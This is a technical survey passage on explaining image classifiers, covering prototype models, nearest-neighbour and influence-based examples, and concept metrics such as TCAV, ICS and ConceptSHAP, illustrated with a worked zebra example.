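IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts without using human labels and passes each part through the network separately. It compares each part with a learned prototype for that part and species. Processing the parts separately removes useful information about how they relate to one another, so the model adds a term for each of the 15 possible pairs, computed from those two parts alone. The logit is the sum of the part and pair terms.

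If these terms are a good explanation, removing a part with a large contribution should change the prediction more than removing one with a small contribution. The rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the actual effects was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models and 0.17 for ProtoPNet. The design favours a high correlation, since removing one part can't alter the terms of the others. This also lets a user predict from the explanation what will happen if a part disappears.

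In the swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of the bird with the same part from another species. The term for the new part favoured the original species in at most 0.5 per cent of cases and the species the part came from in 57 to 80 per cent. The terms for the other parts changed by no more than 0.044. In a model with leakage, a new head, for example, could still have counted as evidence for the original species because of the body.

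Isolation reduced accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, compared with the same model with full attention. That loss seems reasonable for an explanation that locates its evidence correctly.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the model multiplies each part's term by the share of the bird that the part covers, and that share depends on the size of the rest of the bird. The step that divides the bird into parts also uses features of the whole image, so pixels outside a part could shift its borders. When a pair of parts contributes a lot, the explanation does not show how much of the contribution came from each part.

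Isolating parts also does not remove the difference between the network's measure of similarity and a person's. An isolated head has the same compression artefacts as the whole photograph, so a model that depended on them could pass both the removal test and the swap test. To find out whether hue, texture or an artefact causes a match, an analyst would still have to alter these properties one at a time, as Nauta and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues did. IsoPartFormer's prototypes are also learned vectors instead of patches from training photographs, so the training examples it displays for a part may be close to the prototype without being identical to it.

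Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 people, following the protocol of the earlier HIVE user study. With IsoPartFormer's explanations, participants picked the right species out of four in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for ProtoViT and 25 per cent for PDiscoFormer. Although IsoPartFormer's explanations credit the evidence to the right parts, participants predicted the model's decision correctly in only 52 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for ProtoViT. The study reports that IsoPartFormer differed significantly only from PDiscoFormer.

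## Similarity to examples in models without a prototype layer

An analyst can use examples to explain the predictions of an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50, even though it contains no prototypes. The simplest way is to run every training photograph through the trained model, store its activation at one layer, and show the photographs whose activations are closest to the new photograph's. For a photograph of an animal, the nearest neighbours might be four zebras and a horse.

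These neighbours played no part in the prediction, unlike the prototypes built into ProtoPNet. Still, closeness at the last layer before the logits limits how much two predictions can differ. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the zebra logits of two photographs differ by at most the distance between their activations times the length of the weight vector. If the weights have length 2 and the activations are 0.1 apart, the logits differ by at most 0.2. Activations that are far apart can also give the same logit. If the zebra logit equals the first entry, activations of (3, 1) and (3, 9) give the same logit but are 8 apart, because the distance also counts the second entry, which the logit ignores.

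### Three measures of closeness

Which photograph is closest depends on the measure. Besides the Euclidean distance, analysts use the dot product of two activations and the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The table compares a new photograph, whose activation is (3, 1), with three stored ones.

| Stored photograph | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
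|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.99 | 7 |
| B, at (6, 2) | 3.2 | 1.00 | 20 |
| C, at (4, 9) | 8.1 | 0.67 | 21 |

A is nearest by Euclidean distance, B by cosine and C by dot product. C has the largest dot product only because its vector is long. The dot product of the new photograph with itself is 10, so by this measure it is more similar to B and C than to itself. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 puts B first on every measure but discards their lengths, which may matter if, for example, faint stripes produce a short vector and bold stripes a long one in the same direction.

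### Similarities that depend on an arbitrary scale

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the cosines between learned vectors can change while the model's predictions stay the same. They study recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one entry of every user vector by ten and dividing the same entry of every film vector by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between films. For example, two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing their second entries by ten raises it to 0.98, and dividing their first entries by ten instead lowers it to −0.98.

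The proof covers only linear matrix factorisation in which the training penalty applies to the product of the user and item vectors. If training penalises the two sets of vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are good measures of similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three permitted rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

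They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not test this. Part of the argument also applies to ReLU networks, where one can rescale a single channel, not just a whole layer, without changing any prediction, as long as one adjusts the weights applied to it. This changes the cosines as well as the Euclidean distances and dot products, so switching between these three measures does not solve the problem. A trained network has a definite scale for each channel, but a channel with large values does not necessarily matter more to the prediction.

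Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, blames the training objective instead of the cosine. He recommends fixing the vectors' length at 1 during training, as the image-text model CLIP does, because scaling them afterwards keeps any distortion from training. His proof that a fixed length removes the freedom to rescale overlooks some special cases. For example, the two films, scaled to length 1, are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Stretching the first entry of both vectors to 0.87 and shrinking the second to ±0.50 keeps their lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such a rescaling is generally impossible with many films in varied directions, so the advice is still sound for someone training a new model.

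It comes too late for an analyst who has to explain a finished model. For text encoders, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable. More generally, an analyst can rescale the channels, for instance to equal variance, and check whether the nearest neighbours stay the same.

### Prototypes that summarise a data set

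Nearest neighbours explain one prediction at a time. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic to give an overview of thousands of photographs. The method selects a few typical examples as prototypes, along with *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

MMD stands for *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It is the largest gap that any function from a certain family can have between its average over one set and its average over the other. The analyst chooses the family by choosing a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two points, such as k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). This is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n data points x and m prototypes z,

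MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity among the data points, minus twice the average similarity between data points and prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. The first term is fixed, so good prototypes are similar to many data points but not to one another.

Suppose two-thirds of a set of zebra photographs show grass and one-third show snow, and the kernel is 1 for two photographs from the same group and 0 for two from different groups. One grass prototype gives an MMD² of 0.22, one snow prototype gives 0.89, and one of each gives 0.06. Two grass prototypes and one snow give 0 because they match the proportions in the set.

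MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the example that lowers MMD² the most. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) explains that this achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction if the kernel meets certain conditions. To find criticisms, MMD-critic subtracts each point's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the data. With one grass prototype, the difference for a snow photograph is 1/3 − 0 = 0.33, which marks it as underrepresented. MMD-critic looks for large values of either sign, so it can also pick points from groups that the prototypes overrepresent. An extra term keeps the criticisms varied.

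*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a nonnegative weight. In the zebra example, weights of 2/3 for grass and 1/3 for snow bring MMD² to 0 with only two prototypes. At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the highest average similarity to the data after subtracting its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen, then recalculates all the weights. It can also choose examples from one data set to represent another. A rare group tends to get a small weight, which is accurate for a summary but may not be what the analyst needs. *UniPROT*, a newer method based on optimal transport, makes all the weights equal. The paper reports that this improves the representation of minority classes.

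Such prototypes may summarise the data without describing the model. When MMD-critic compares photographs by their pixel values, it never runs the classifier, so it would select the same photographs for a trained network and an untrained one. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) lists MMD-critic and ProtoDash among methods for understanding data. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) describes MMD-critic as useful for exploring data but not yet extended to explaining a model.

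An analyst can make the prototypes depend on the model by comparing activations instead of pixels. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo did this for photographs of two dog breeds, using 2,048 activations per photograph from an image network. *TraNCE* (2025) uses the MMD-critic objective to choose image regions that illustrate the concepts found in a convolutional network. Prototypes chosen from activations show how one layer groups the images, but not which differences between the groups affect the logits.

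The evidence that people benefit is slight, and it also concerns the data rather than people's ability to predict what a classifier would do. In a pilot study that Jitkrittum reproduces, four men assigned new animal pictures to one of six groups. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone and 55 per cent with randomly chosen pictures.

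### Which training examples changed the prediction

A training example can resemble a new input yet have almost no effect on the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as a fixed multiple of its size, and the training data contain a house of size 1 that sold for 1 and a house of size 10 that sold for 30. The least-squares multiple is 2.98, so the model predicts 2.98 for a new house of size 1. Refitting the model without the small house, the new house's nearest neighbour, changes the prediction only to 3.00, whereas refitting it without the large house changes it to 1.00.

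*Influence functions* estimate this kind of effect without retraining the model. They use the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, which for a classifier is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. As Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Koh and Liang defined the influence of a training example in 2017 as the amount by which the loss on the test input would rise if that example were missing from the training set. For a new input with no label, one uses the predicted class. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

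g(test) · H⁻¹ g(train)

Each g is a gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not with respect to an activation as in TCAV. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Up to that factor, H⁻¹g(train) estimates how the weights shift when the training example is removed, and multiplying it by g(test) gives the effect of that shift on the test loss.

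A simpler measure leaves out H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A small training step on one example changes the loss on another by about minus the step size times this product, so if the product is positive, the step lowers the loss on the second example. *Gradient cosine* also divides by the lengths of the gradients, so it compares the directions in which the two examples would move the weights and ignores the size of each move.

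A training example can have little influence on a prediction even if it is identical to the input. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing one changes little because the other remains, but removing both might change the prediction a lot. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* notes that influence functions are designed for single data points and that extending them to groups relied on a heuristic. The influence formula is also only approximate for deep networks, and checking whether it finds the responsible examples requires a model with a planted signal.

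### Three tests of the measures

Hanawa and colleagues tested fourteen measures on two image, two text and two tabular data sets. In the *model randomisation test*, they ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, once with a trained model and once with the same kind of model at random initial weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure depends little on what the model has learned. The *identical class test* requires the most similar training example to have the class that the model predicted for the test input. The *identical subclass test* uses models trained on merged classes, such as one class that contains both cats and frogs. If the test input is a cat, the most similar training example must also be a cat, not a frog.

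The table gives the results for nine of the measures, averaged over the experiments.

| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
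| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence (a cosine version) | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The dot products and the influence function scored low for the same reason that photograph C ranked as most similar. A few training examples had very long vectors, so they came up as the most similar ones for test inputs of every class. The cosine versions avoid this.

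Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, but its near-perfect score on the class test is due in large part to the labels. They show that for logistic regression, gradient cosine is the cosine of the inputs times the cosine of the *residuals*. A residual is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class. With two classes, the residuals of differently labelled examples point in exactly opposite directions, so two identical photographs labelled "zebra" and "horse" have a gradient cosine of −1. Distances between activations don't use the labels, so their score of 88 per cent is better evidence of how the model arranges the classes. The labels can't explain the subclass result, because the residuals alone did no better than chance there.

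The subclass column also shows that nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer did no better than nearest neighbours in the raw inputs. That layer may have lost some of the differences between cats and frogs, because the model did not need to tell them apart when they were merged into one class.

The class tests measure plausibility, as Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score does not mean that influence functions misestimate the effect of training examples on a prediction. A photograph of a horse, for example, can affect a zebra prediction by helping to set the boundary between the classes. The randomisation test does check faithfulness, but passing it is only a minimum requirement.

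### Scoring a whole set of prototypes

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, which rates a set of prototypes on nine criteria, each meant to run from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. Seven of the criteria come from an earlier list of twelve properties by Nauta and colleagues. The table gives the range of scores on heartbeat recordings for two prototype methods, MAP and MSP, with five trained models each.

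| Criterion | What ProtoScore calculates | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs with the same predicted class as their prototype | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Consistency | Closeness of prototypes from different training runs | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Continuity | Closeness of an input's prototypes before and after adding noise | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes | 0.30–0.43 | 0.33–0.49 |
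| Covariate complexity | How clearly each prototype belongs to one cluster | 0.65–0.69 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Compactness | A score that falls as the number of prototypes rises | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | Closeness of inputs to their nearest prototype | 0.60–0.69 | 0.43–0.66 |
| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype near the centre | 0.57–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Cohesion of latent space | How well separated the clusters are | 0.63–0.66 | 0.39–0.73 |
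| Total | Average of the nine | 0.65–0.68 | 0.56–0.64 |

Monke and colleagues conclude that MAP produces better prototypes overall, though they warn that a total can hide weaknesses. MAP's lead comes entirely from input completeness, and without that criterion both methods would average 0.66. MSP scores higher on correctness, the criterion most closely tied to the model's predictions.

Several scores also depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations. For example, confidence is exp(−d), where d is the average distance from an input to its nearest prototype, so doubling the scale would lower a confidence of 0.61 to 0.37.

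ProtoScore requires a prototype model with a decoder that turns prototypes back into inputs, so it can't score examples that MMD-critic selects for an ordinary classifier. ProtoScore's correctness test is easy to adapt, though, because the selected examples are already real inputs. The analyst can run each one through the classifier and count how often its nearest neighbors get the same predicted class.

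## Why the three metrics disagree about the same model

Correctly calculated additive attributions, TCAV scores and prototype similarities can seem to contradict one another. A model small enough to work through by hand shows why.

### One zebra model, three metrics

Suppose one layer of a classifier has only three activations: a₁ for stripes, a₂ for body shape and a₃ for grass. The rest of the network turns them into a zebra logit:

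z = 4 · min(a₁, 1) + a₂

Stripes raise the logit by 4 per unit until a₁ reaches 1 and have no further effect after that. Grass does not affect the logit. A photograph with activations (2, 1, 0) has a logit of 4 + 1 = 5.

For the additive attribution, let the baseline be (0, 0, 0), where the logit is 0. On the straight line from the baseline to the photograph, the gradient for stripes is 4 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 2. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the total change in a₁, which is 2, so stripes get an attribution of 4. Body shape gets 1 and grass gets 0. Shapley values with the same baseline equal these attributions, because the logit is a sum of functions that each depend on only one activation.

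TCAV uses the gradient at the photograph itself, and that gradient is (0, 1, 0). A CAV that represents only stripes is (1, 0, 0), so the sensitivity to stripes is 0.

The table adds three more zebra photographs, all with a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0. The tilted CAV is (1, 0.1, 0) scaled to length 1, so it points slightly towards body shape. The last column uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula with ε = 0.0001 and a prototype at (2, 1, 0).

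| Photograph | a₁ | Logit | Attribution of stripes | Sensitivity, pure CAV | Sensitivity, tilted CAV | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 9.21 |
| B | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.08 | 0.37 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

With the pure CAV, only photograph C has a positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0.25. Yet C is the photograph in which stripes contributed least to the logit. With the tilted CAV, all four sensitivities are positive and the score is 1.

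Photographs A, B and D have the same logit, but their similarities to the prototype range from 9.21 to 0.69. If the zebra in photograph A stood on grass, so that a₃ were 1, the photograph's similarity to the prototype would fall from 9.21 to 0.69 while its logit stayed at 5.

The prototype similarity can change without a matching change in the logit because the analyst chose the prototype after training and the model doesn't use it. In a prototype network, the logit would change too. If the similarity were added to the zebra logit with a weight of 1, adding grass would lower the logit by 8.5.

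### A small step and the whole distance

The attribution of 4 is the total change in the logit as a₁ goes from 0 (no stripes) to 2. The sensitivity of 0 is the logit's rate of change as a₁ starts to increase from 2. Changing a₁ and running the rest of the model confirms both. Setting a₁ to 0 lowers the logit from 5 to 1, and raising it to 2.1 leaves the logit at 5.

The cause is *saturation*, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as the flattening of a model's output around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate it with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients. This function equals min(x, 1), so the stripes term in the zebra model is four times their function. They consider a method defective if it gives zero attribution to a feature that changes the output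 and is the only difference between the input and the baseline.

Some attribution methods have this defect and would agree with TCAV about photograph A. Input × gradient, which multiplies each value by its gradient, gives stripes 0, body shape 1 and grass 0, so it accounts for only 1 of the 5 logits. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a well-known problem. The disagreement between 4 and 0 therefore comes from the size of the change each method considers, and would remain if both methods scored concepts or both scored features.

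Saturation makes TCAV hard to interpret for the most typical members of a class. The model's zebra score may be insensitive to stripes in an image of a heavily striped zebra but highly sensitive to them in an image of a faintly striped one.

### One photograph and a whole class

The attribution of 4 logits is for photograph A alone, while the TCAV score of 0.25 is for the whole class. Averaging the attributions over the four photographs gives a value for the class, 3.5 logits, but the units still differ because a TCAV score is the fraction of photographs whose class logit increases in the concept's direction.

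*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) still counts the fraction of examples with positive sensitivity to a concept, as TCAV does, but computes that sensitivity with Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient. In the zebra model, with no tilt in the CAV, all four photographs would then count as positive and the score would be 1. This deals with saturation, but the score still doesn't reflect that stripes added only half as much to photograph C as to the others.

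### Activations that the output ignores

Grass lowers the similarity because, as with nearest neighbours, the distance includes activations that don't affect the logit. Differences in the activations that do can also cancel out in the logit but not in the distance. For example, an animal with activations (0, 5, 0) has a logit of 5, the same as photograph A, but its similarity to the prototype is only 0.05.

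An analyst could weight each activation by how much it matters, as Keane and Kenny's twin systems do with the features of a house. But gradients and attributions again give different results. Weighting by the gradient at photograph A removes both grass and stripes from the distance, so a horse of the same shape would count as identical to the zebra. Weighting by the attributions of 4, 1 and 0 removes only grass.

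### What each number is relative to

The attribution also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), the base value is 4, stripes get 0 and body shape gets 1. The attribution of stripes now agrees with their sensitivity. This baseline would suit someone who wants to know why photograph A scores higher than a picture of stripes with no animal in it. Both images have enough stripes, so stripes don't explain the difference in score.

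The reference for prototype similarity is the stored example, or prototype. If the prototype were at (2, 1, 1), the zebra on grass would score 9.21 and the one without grass 0.69. The reference for the TCAV score is the probe set, which determines the direction of the CAV.

### Errors and answers to different questions

The 4 and the 0 for photograph A are both correct, but we can't conclude from the 0 that stripes played no part in the prediction, or from the 4 that more stripes would raise the logit further.

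The similarity of 0.69 for the zebra on grass also correctly measures closeness. An analyst would be wrong to read it as a sign of lower confidence in the zebra class, because the logit has not changed.

The TCAV score of 1 correctly describes the tilted direction, but an analyst who reports it as the effect of stripes is reporting an error in the CAV. The tilt is about 6 degrees, much less than the 26 to 36 degrees that Schmalwasser and colleagues found between two common estimators. A tilt of the same size away from body shape would leave the score at 0.25, because the score counts only positive sensitivities, so a negative one has the same effect as a zero. Photographs A, B and D are what Wenkmann and Garreau call borderline points, so the score could still jump with a more precise CAV as long as some tilt remained.

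The pure CAV's score of 0.25 is also easy to misread. The sensitivity is positive for a quarter of the photographs and zero for the rest, but a reader used to treating 0.5 as neutral would conclude that stripes usually count against a zebra. Reporting the share of zeros separately would prevent this mistake.

In a real network nobody knows which activations represent stripes, so it is harder to tell whether the metrics disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things. An analyst can still make the three numbers more comparable by using the same layer, photographs and output, and by changing the activations along the CAV by a stated amount. If two methods meant to predict the result of that change disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

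### Integrating along the path for a concept

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply the remedy for saturation to concepts. Their *Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity* (ICS) for an activation a, a baseline a′ and a CAV v of length 1 is

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

The first factor is how far the activation has moved from the baseline in the concept's direction. The second is the average sensitivity along that path, whereas TCAV uses the sensitivity at the end of it. For photograph A, with the pure CAV and a zero baseline, both factors are 2, so the ICS is 4, the same as the attribution of stripes. With the tilted CAV, both factors are 2.09 and the ICS is 4.37. The tilt raises the ICS by only 9 per cent, but it raised the TCAV score from 0.25 to 1.

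To describe a class, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS over its inputs, which gives 3.5 for the four zebras.

ICS scores do not necessarily add up to the change in the output. The tilted stripes CAV and a pure body-shape CAV give 4.37 + 1 = 5.37, more than the logit of 5, because both vectors have a body-shape component. The sum would be exact if the CAVs were at right angles to one another and together spanned the whole layer, but a dozen CAVs cannot span a layer of 100,352 activations.

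The result also depends on the baseline. Besides black and white images, Schrouff and colleagues propose two baselines designed for concepts. The *concept-forgetting* baseline moves the activation back along the CAV by a distance λ that the analyst chooses, and the ICS is then the output before the move minus the output after it. For photograph A, λ = 1 moves the activation to (1, 1, 0), where the logit is still 5, so the ICS for stripes is 0. With λ = 2, it is 4. The *concept-occluding* baseline moves the activation to the boundary of the classifier that produced the CAV. If that boundary lies at a₁ = 0.5, the logit there is 3 and the ICS for stripes is 2. Each result is correct for its baseline, so a reader needs to know which baseline the analyst used.

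### Visual-TCAV: attribution weighted by a concept

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, also integrate gradients from an all-zero activation, but they use the CAV in a different way. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Build a *concept map* by multiplying each channel of the photograph's activation by its weight and adding the results at each position. Negative values become 0. The rest run from 0 to 1, where 0 is typical of the contrasting pictures and 1 of the concept pictures.
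3. Compute Integrated Gradients for every activation, discard the negative values, and rescale the others. Their sum becomes the class's gain in logit over the baseline, divided by the largest gain of any class.
4. Multiply each attribution by its channel's weight, with negative weights set to 0 and the largest set to 1, and by the concept map at its position. The sum is the *concept attribution*.

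In photograph A, if zebra is the class with the largest gain, the attributions of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With the pure CAV and a concept map of 1, the Visual-TCAV score for stripes is 0.8. With the tilted CAV it is 0.82, because a tenth of body shape's 0.2 is added. Visual-TCAV is therefore about as robust to the tilt as ICS.

The concept map can give two photographs different concept attributions even when their logits are the same. Suppose the striped pictures in the probe set typically have a₁ = 2 and the others have a₁ = 0. Photograph B, with a₁ = 1.5, then has a concept map of 0.75 and a concept attribution of 0.6, although its logit and feature attributions are the same as photograph A's. Photograph C's concept attribution is 0.17, about a fifth of A's, although stripes added half as much to its logit as to A's.

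The rescaling also makes a concept's attribution to one class depend on the gains for other classes. If the gain for "horse" were twice the gain for "zebra", the concept attribution of stripes to "zebra" would halve, even if the zebra logit stayed the same. Because the method keeps only positive attributions, it also can't show that a concept counts against a class.

De Santis and colleagues warn against adding up concept attributions, because concepts can overlap. A wheel is part of a car, for example, so the two concepts share much of the same evidence. For the same reason, the method can't show whether the analyst has overlooked an important concept. It is more useful for explaining individual mistakes. In one example, a network labelled an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The concept map shows where the network detected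 the spots, which can help the user notice if a CAV responds to the wrong thing.

De Santis and colleagues compute a class-level score by averaging over about 200 photographs. If a concept appears in only some of them, they average over only those, such as church interiors for "pews". The score measures how much pews matter when they are present, whereas a TCAV score for the class "church" would also include photographs of steeples.

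### ConceptSHAP: shares of a set's completeness

A concept can have a high score even when the whole set of concepts explains little of the model's behaviour. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore begins by scoring the set for *completeness*, which is how well the model can still classify when it receives only the concept scores.

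To calculate it, they take the dot product of each patch's activation with each concept vector and set low values to zero. A small network g, with 500 hidden units, learns to turn these concept scores back into activations. The later layers of the original model, which stay fixed, then make a prediction from them. Completeness is

η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

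If guessing gives 50 per cent, the model 90 and the concepts 80, η is 30/40 = 0.75.

*ConceptSHAP* divides η among the concepts by Shapley's rule. Suppose stripes alone reach 0.6, body shape alone 0.4 and both together 0.9. Stripes add 0.6 if added first and 0.5 if added after body shape, so their share is the average, 0.55, and body shape gets 0.35. These shares sum to 0.9 and measure recovered accuracy, so they can't be compared with an attribution of 4 logits. If stripes and body shape were each enough to pick out every zebra, each would get 0.5, even though the zebra model gives one of them four times as many logits as the other.

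Completeness can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues use the example of a model that combines independent coin flips with XOR, which for two flips returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing one flip is no better than guessing, while knowing both gives the answer, so each flip gets a score of 0.5. Yeh and colleagues point out that the TCAV score may miss such concepts because it relies on a small step in one direction to capture the effect. For example, the smooth function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ matches XOR on two flips, so its output is 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its sensitivity to x₁ is 1 at the first input and −1 at the second, so the TCAV score for x₁ is a neutral 0.5.

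The measure's weak point is g, which can learn to infer missing concepts from the ones it receives. If every zebra in the data stood on grass and no other animal did, g could turn the grass score into a full set of zebra activations. Grass alone would then have a completeness of 1, although the zebra logit does not depend on it. The conditional value function for Shapley values has the same problem. Keeping the later layers fixed ties the measure to the model, as Yeh and colleagues intend, but does not prevent g from making such inferences.

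The problem could arise in the paper's own results for a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. The method found concepts in this network by searching for vectors that raise completeness and lie close to groups of similar patches. One of the 53 concepts was grass, which scored as important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The network may well use grass as evidence, but the score alone can't distinguish this from a correlation that only g exploits.

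A second experiment, on film reviews, shows how much a share of accuracy can differ from an effect on the output. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of each concept to the test reviews and measured the average prediction, where higher means more positive. Before they added the phrases, the average was 0.516.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases |
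|---|---|---|
| 1, direct criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2, milder negative comments | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3, mostly about the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4, strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The first concept moved the prediction by far the most, but the second had the higher ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second helps with mildly negative reviews that the first would miss. The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.90, not 0.97, which would make sense if the empty set of concepts had scored 0.07 instead of 0.

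### Concept Relevance Propagation: one channel at a time

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a logit back to the pixels in the same way that PRP, the method Xu-Darme and colleagues used to locate prototype matches, traces a similarity score. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, extend LRP to concepts. In the basic rule, a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ passes to each of its inputs i the amount

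Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the input's value times its weight and zⱼ is the sum of these products. The shares add up to Rⱼ, so no relevance is lost between layers. *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP) stops at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but one channel to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The result is a separate heat map for each channel, and its total is the channel's contribution to the logit. Contributions from all the channels in a layer add up to the logit.

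For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heat map highlighted the head and other parts of the body. CRP divided this attribution among channels that responded to red spots, black eyes and dotted textures. A dotted-texture channel contributed the most.

CRP has no path to integrate along, so whether it restores the 4 for stripes depends on how the network is built. Two networks can compute the zebra logit with different steps:

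| Network | Calculation | Stripes | Body shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 − 4 · ReLU(1 − a₁) + a₂ | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 4a₁ − 4 · ReLU(a₁ − 1) + a₂ | 4 | 1 |

The relevances are calculated for photograph A using the basic rule, which gives constants nothing. In the first network, the ReLU outputs 0 when a₁ is 2, so it receives no relevance and passes none to stripes. Body shape, the only other input, gets all 5. In the second network, stripes get 8 directly and −4 through the ReLU. The two networks return the same logit for every input.

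Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution should not depend on how a network is implemented, and criticise LRP because its attributions can. Practitioners also choose among several variants of LRP's propagation rule, and *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) found that three of them gave explanations that differed in faithfulness and complexity. Both problems also affect CRP because it is built on LRP.

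It also treats each channel as one concept, which Achtibat and colleagues present as a simplification. If superposition spreads "striped" over many channels, no single heat map will show it. The analyst doesn't supply concept examples, so somebody has to work out what each channel represents. Achtibat and colleagues do this by looking at pictures, and acknowledge that the names they choose are subjective.

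Researchers usually choose example pictures for a channel by finding those that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose those in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, a method they call *Relevance Maximization*. In the zebra model, the grass channel is strongly active in many photographs but is never relevant to "zebra", so this method would not offer grass as an example of what the model uses. This avoids one weakness of choosing examples by distance.

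### FaCT: a model whose logits are sums of concepts

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the model so that concept contributions add up to the logit by design. They start from a B-cos network, in which a unit with a weight vector w of length 1 responds to an input x with

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

The second factor, which depends on the cosine between the input and the weights, reduces the response unless the two point in nearly the same direction. For any one input, the cosine is fixed and no constants are added, so each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A chain of such units does too, but the weights differ from input to input.

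Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a *sparse autoencoder* partway through the network, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit.

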